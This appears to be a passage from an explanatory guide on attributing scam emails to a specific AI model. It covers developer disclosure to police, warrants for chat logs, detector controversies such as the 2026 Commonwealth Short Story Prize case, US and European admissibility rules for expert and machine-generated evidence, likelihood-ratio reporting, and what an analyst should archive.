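Google publishes comparable reports. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, Google Threat Intelligence Group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google can therefore sometimes compare what attackers asked its model with what they did in a victim's network. The other two developers have to get the network evidence from someone else.

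### Getting a name from the company

If a bank sends the developer a tip, the developer may ban the account but will not normally identify the customer. The police need legal authority to get that information. OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before the company's American arm discloses any user data, except in emergencies. It requires a warrant for the content of chats. Requests about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland go to OpenAI's Irish company, under Irish law.

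The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data came to light in October 2025. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the investigation, which concerned dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The sites' administrator had told undercover agents about using ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges. One was a harmless prompt about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character, according to Cyber Security News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*. The agents asked OpenAI to find the account behind those exchanges. *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (Winston & Strawn, 2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in the District of Maine.

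This is very close to what a fraud investigator would want, a search that starts with text and identifies a customer. But the Maine agents did not have to work out which system produced the text, because the suspect had told them.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, reports a later case in which the FBI followed the usual order, identifying the suspect before seeking the prompts. Because agents could name the account, they were able to obtain the suspect's prompts to Grok with a warrant to xAI. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and replies are "contents" under the Stored Communications Act, the American law on access to stored messages, and that the government treated them as such in its own paperwork in the Maine case. The same law lets an agency require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while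 the agency applies for a warrant. In a case like the invented one, police should first require the provider to preserve its records.

Searches that start with text are controversial because they can sweep in innocent people. Pfefferkorn reasons that if OpenAI can find the one account that typed a given prompt, it can also list every account that typed it. A demand for such a list would conflict with OpenAI's rule that demands must clearly identify the accounts concerned. She compares these searches to geofence warrants, which demand data on everyone who was in a certain place. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, until Google changed how it stores location data and could no longer comply. The digital rights group EFF says courts are beginning to find such broad demands unconstitutional.

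For this reason, a request based on a default name should fail. A request based on three sentences a victim wrote would be much easier to defend, because only someone who had received them could have pasted them into a prompt.

### Models that leave no record

None of these checks identifies the sender if the operators run an open-weight model on their own machine. Meta has no log of what CopyCop's Llama models wrote. A watermark like the one described above doesn't help either, because the software that picks the tokens adds it, and an operator can use software that doesn't. PLMJ reports that the EU code recommends building the watermark into the model, which would be harder to avoid, but an operator could try to train it away. A planted fingerprint may remain in the parameters, but nobody can test for it without access to the model.

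Banning accounts has no effect on a system that runs on local models. Anthropic banned a customer who had used Claude to design a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but it acknowledges that the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on local models.

Some use of open-weight models does leave records, because many people run them through hosting companies instead of buying the hardware. If the emails in the invented case came from Kimi K3, Moonshot might have no record of them while a hosting company had the complete prompts. The investigator would then have to find out which host the operators paid, perhaps from their bank records. If the operators run the model themselves, the evidence is on their own servers, which is where Recorded Future found the login page that helped expose CopyCop.

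## Presenting the finding in a report or in court

The investigator in the invented case could use the result in a request to Anthropic, a public warning about the scam, or testimony at a trial. A mistake does more harm in a public warning than in a request, and more still at a trial, so each use needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

A likelihood ratio of 5 or 10 is enough for a request if the letter admits the uncertainty. Police need somewhat more for a search warrant. American law requires probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a "fair probability" of finding evidence. A comparison of wording helped to meet that standard in 1996, when the FBI compared the Unabomber's published manifesto with Ted Kaczynski's letters and essays and used the results in its application to search his cabin. Mikros reports that twelve items connected the manifesto with Kaczynski's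 writings, among them "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably". These are ordinary expressions, and only the combination pointed to him. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998, so no jury evaluated the comparison.

A similar comparison that points to Claude is much less useful to the police, because millions of people use the same model.

### The short-story accusation

A public attribution reaches readers who can't check it, and the accused person may have no chance to respond first. In May 2026, Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", which the literary magazine *Granta* published. QOSHE's *What do the Commonwealth Writers Prize AI allegations mean for prizes* (2026) reports that users on X posted results from the detector Pangram that labeled the whole text as AI-written. Ethan Mollick, a University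 of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, wrote that it looked like a "100% AI generated story", and his view quickly gained support, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Some users claimed that the author's photograph also looked AI-generated, Dawn's *Short story contest marred by ‘AI allegations’* (2026) reports. *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for it.

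The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, instead interviewed the regional winners about how they had worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. Its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that it avoided AI tools because of concerns about ownership and consent, and because such tools can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. On June 22, the Foundation announced it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. Nazir then won the overall prize (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

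Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's maker, argue that *Granta* was "just a few months early", because the newest models detect AI text about as well as specialized detectors. In their tests, Gemini 4 Carbon falsely flagged one of 9,687 human texts and Pangram flagged none. But Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human. Some of the flagged articles may be AI-written, so the true error rate is uncertain. The prize received more than 7,800 entries. If people had written all of them, there would be about one false accusation at a rate of one in 9,687 and 39 at a rate of 0.5%.

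Drafts are better evidence about a particular story because they record how the author wrote it and the author can explain them, though a model can write drafts too. For a fraud investigator, the closest equivalents are the developer's logs and the files on a suspect's computer. A public warning that lacks such evidence should describe the resemblance but not name anyone as the model's user.

### What an American court asks of an expert

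In most fraud trials, the identity of the model won't matter, because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant took part in the deception, whether a person or a model drafted the emails. The finding becomes relevant if, for example, the defendant paid for Claude and used no other model. Even then, if a fifth of the people who could have run the scam also use Claude, certain proof that Claude wrote the emails would give a likelihood ratio of only 5 in favor of the defendant's guilt. Finding the victim's own words in the defendant's prompts would be far stronger evidence.

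In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. This standard applies to the four conditions, not to the expert's conclusion, so a judge could admit a finding that only slightly favors Claude as the source if the method behind it were sound.

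In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that help a judge decide whether a method is reliable. They are whether others can test it, whether it has undergone peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among specialists. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists. The methods in the invented case do unequally well on three of these factors:

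| Method | Can the other side test it? | Error rate | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default names | Yes, while the model version is available | Measurable for a given set of prompts, but nobody knows how often scammers copy names | None, so results depend on the analyst's prompts |
| Copied passages | Partly, because most training data is secret | Measured within single open models, not for choosing between developers | None for how long or rare a match must be |
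| Style classifiers | Yes, if the analyst hands over the classifier and samples | Published, but accuracy ranges from 81% on original answers to 36% on rewrites | Established measures such as Burrows's Delta, but no agreed test conditions |
| Training-order test | Only with the developer's records | Follows from the random order of the data | A fixed calculation that leaves the analyst few choices |

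The training-order test has the best-supported error rate, but outsiders can't run it on Claude. A jury will understand default names immediately, but may find them more convincing than the numbers justify.

Peer review and acceptance are weak points for all four methods. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026. Desai and colleagues posted their preprint on December 1, 2026, so an opposing lawyer can argue that specialists have had little time to find its faults, though *Daubert* does not require publication. Researchers broadly agree that models have measurable tendencies, but they disagree about how much a short text can show, and Cebrian and colleagues argue that identifying the exact model is often impossible. Attribution evidence would probably have the most trouble in New York and the other states that still follow the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on general acceptance.

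### Rule 707 and witnesses who are not experts

Rule 702 covers experts, but a bank employee could tell the jury what a chatbot had answered. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no American rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Bellin proposes extending it to statements by AI, according to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

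The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has proposed another solution. Its Rule 707, published for comment on August 15, 2025, would have applied the conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, reprints the text. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), writes that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought the rule premature, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already face the problem, especially in criminal cases. One witness, whose testimony appears in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026), searched in January 2026 and found no case in which anyone had offered a generative model's conclusions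 without an expert.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It drafted a revised version that applies only to artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. Validation tests could replace the expert only in exceptional circumstances. The committee planned to consult technology specialists that fall. Its October 15 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026).

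In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules. The gap that Bellin describes therefore remains for now.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for claims that AI fabricated evidence. Under this draft, a defendant who says the emails were faked to frame him would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The prosecution would then have to show that the emails are more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text, but the survey behind the committee's discussion covered photographs, video and audio. Fifteen of the 931 judges who responded had seen a party challenge such evidence as a deepfake.

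### England, Canada and continental Europe

England has no statute equivalent to Rule 702. The Law Commission recommended a statutory reliability test in 2011, but the government declined to introduce one, and similar factors were instead added to the practice directions for criminal courts. Under these directions, judges should consider the quality of the expert's data, the validity of the methods, how safely the conclusion follows, and whether the expert has allowed for the margin of uncertainty. Where specialists disagree, experts must also summarize the range of opinion, which for attribution by style includes the view that it can't identify an exact model.

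Expert witnesses in England may soon also have to disclose their use of AI. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report on civil cases, covers experts' reports as well as lawyers' documents. The Council proposes that experts explain how they used AI, according to Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI for preparing court*. Under this proposal, an analyst who asked Claude Fable 5.2 to suggest candidates would have to say so, even if the final result came from a different method.

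Courts in continental Europe often appoint the expert themselves and weigh the report freely, with no separate hearing on admissibility. They are therefore more likely to give a weak method less weight than to exclude it. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the Council's published guidance for judges, which applies the ordinary rules of evidence to AI. It cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage. An American appeals court took a similar approach in *United States v. Peterson* (2019), approving the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages because nothing connected it to the case.

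### Rulings on authorship and AI detectors

No court appears to have ruled yet on expert testimony about which model wrote a text, so the closest guide is how courts treat testimony about human authorship. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI analyst point out similarities between threatening letters and the defendant's known writings. The judge did not let him testify that the defendant was the author, because the method had no established error rate or recognized standard. A court might limit an expert on default names in the same way, letting the jury hear how often each model produces "Elena Vasquez" but not the claim that Claude wrote the page.

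Rulings on AI detectors come mainly from disputes between students and schools, where judges ask whether the institution acted reasonably and don't apply *Daubert*. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to withdraw its punishment of a student for using AI on a history project. A detector had flagged the work, but the teacher also had a revision history showing about 52 minutes of work, compared with seven to nine hours for most classmates, and the text cited books that don't exist. In *Newby v. Adelphi University*, a New York judge set aside a finding against a student whose essay the Turnitin detector had flagged, because the university had no valid basis for the finding.

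These cases are consistent with the Commonwealth Foundation's approach. A detector's result can start an inquiry, but the outcome depends on evidence of how somebody produced the text.

### Reporting a ratio instead of a conclusion

Many forensic scientists report a likelihood ratio and leave the probability of each explanation to the court. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends this in a 2015 guideline, which also gives an example scale for putting ratios into words. On that scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 gives weak support, 10 to 100 moderate support, and 100 to 1,000 moderately strong support. Even the ratio of 117 that one earlier calculation gave for the names on the team page would barely count as moderately strong support.

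The ratio alone does not justify the statement "Claude wrote this," which also requires a starting probability. That probability depends on facts outside the analyst's expertise, such as what else the police found. Treating a ratio of 117 as odds of 117 to 1 that Claude was the source is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

The word "wrote" also suggests a single author, although the operators, a model and a translation program may all have shaped the same email. The analyst can instead write, "The wording is more probable if Claude drafted it than if GPT did," which states only what they measured.

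English courts have been wary of likelihood ratios based on poor data. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction after an expert had used one to evaluate a shoe mark without telling the jury how he had reached his opinion. It said that experts should not use such calculations without a firm statistical base like the one for DNA. Probing gives better data than the shoe expert had, because the analyst can collect thousands of answers from each model. But the rate at which scammers copy names and the choice of prompts are still partly guesswork. A report for an English court should therefore give the counts and explain any verbal phrase it uses, such as "moderate support".

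### A frontier model's verdict as evidence

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court considered evidence from an expert who had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check a calculation of investment losses but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot the same investment question on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The answers differ by only about 0.3%, but the judge thought the variation called the chatbot's reliability into question. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence so that the court can first examine its reliability.

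The same objection applies if an analyst asks Claude Fable 5.2 who wrote an email, because the answer can change from one run to the next. Desai and colleagues tested three leading models on whether a human or an AI wrote a document. Replacing every year in 190 dated documents with 2026 changed at most four of each model's verdicts per question, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. These verdicts are therefore fairly stable, but not identical between runs. The analyst also can't prevent the developer from changing or withdrawing the model before the trial.

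The model's explanation doesn't solve this, because it can be persuasive but unsound. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date older than modern chatbots. When it used this argument on texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. A fake investment firm's claim to have served clients since 2009 could lead to the same mistake.

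Under the committee's draft note to Rule 707, a judge should usually find a method's reliability unproven if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The side offering such a verdict can overcome this with an expert and with validation studies that show a low error rate. The judge would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced or audited, and whether the other side has access to it.

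An analyst could meet some of these conditions by measuring the model's errors, as one would for any instrument. The analyst would run every scam email through the model ten times, then do the same with emails from known sources. At the $27 per 1,000 documents that Desai and colleagues report for GPT-6.1 Sol, ten runs of 60 scam emails cost about $16, and 160 sets of 60 emails from known sources cost about $260 per run. The saved answers would still show the error rate after the developer withdrew the model. But the defense could no longer test the model on texts of its own choosing, and a judge might reasonably exclude the model's verdict for that reason.

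It's therefore better to use a frontier model for leads and rely at trial on a method that both sides can run. A logistic regression classifier gives the same answer every time it runs on the same text. An open-weight model gives nearly the same token probabilities on any suitable machine, and no developer can withdraw a saved copy.

### A model statement for the invented case

The table below compares a statement that the evidence supports with one that goes beyond it. It assumes the investigator has followed the procedures for names and style, and all the results are invented.

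| Part | Supported statement | Overclaiming statement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The results fit Claude best. They do not exclude Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or a model trained on Claude's output. | Claude wrote the emails. |
| Candidates | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, in the versions available when the site went up. | We compared the emails with Claude. |
| Data | One team page and 60 emails, probably from one operator. The emails contain about 8,000 tokens after removal of the template. | Sixty separate emails all point the same way. |
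| Names | Both names appeared in 288 of 3,000 answers from Claude, 60 of 6,000 from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 together, and none of 3,000 from each other family. They also appeared on 3 of 3,000 other scam sites. | "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" are a unique Claude fingerprint. |
| Ratio for the names | About 9 for Claude against Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 (weak support), and about 48 against each other family (moderate support). | The odds are 48 to 1 that Claude is the source. |
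| Style | The classifier attributed 31 emails to Claude. In test sets of 60, the number was 28 to 40 for Claude, 20 to 33 for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and at most 15 for the others. | Most of the emails matched Claude. |
| Error rate | On 200 new sets from known sources, the procedure named the right group of models 172 times, gave no answer 20 times, and named the wrong group 8 times (4%). | Our AI identifies the source with 98% accuracy. |
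| Alternatives | The operators may have copied the names or put them in the prompt, a person may have edited the emails, or the true model may be missing from the list. | No other explanation is credible. |

The ratio of 9 is Claude's rate of 9.6% divided by 1.1%, which is the 1% rate for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 plus 0.1% for copying. The ratio of 48 is the earlier result for an unknown Claude version. The copying figure is probably too high, because Claude may have made some of the three other sites, so both ratios are cautious. The supported statement doesn't multiply the result for the names by the result for style, because the two may not be independent.

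Opus 5.5's score on texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models doesn't measure how often the answer "Anthropic" is correct. The 98% in the overclaiming column looks credible because it resembles that score.

The bank's request to Anthropic can be much shorter. The bank could write that the site's names and style resemble Claude's and that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 remain possible sources, then ask for a search for three passages the victims wrote. A public warning needs to mention the alternatives too, because a headline that names only Claude will suggest that Anthropic's customers ran the scam.

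### What to archive

The evidence file starts with the original emails and page captures. The analyst should calculate a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and record when the hash was made. Daniel Capra, the reporter to the American rules committee, has suggested a list of warning signs that an item may be fabricated, including missing metadata, gaps in custody, and a copy offered without the original file. Emails that customers kept only as screenshots therefore weaken the case, and the analyst should label these so that the results can be recalculated without them.

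For every test, the file should contain:

- the exact model label and the date and time of each request, plus a copy of the parameters for open-weight models
- the full prompts, including any system prompt, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- every raw answer, including refusals and answers without a marker
- the list of markers, with proof that it existed before the tests
- the classifier, its training samples, the code, and the results of all test sets, including failed attempts

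Small changes in a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol became more than ten percentage points better at recognizing human ideas in AI-written prose when Desai and colleagues asked it to list its observations before giving a verdict. An analyst who saved only the verdicts could not show which prompt had produced them.

The person who ran the tests should also be available to testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert may not present an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion when those statements were made for use in a prosecution. According to Furman, most lower courts have since read the decision to bar the expert from even relying on such statements. If a contractor ran the 3,000 prompts for each model and the bank's investigator only read the summary, the prosecution may need the contractor to testify.
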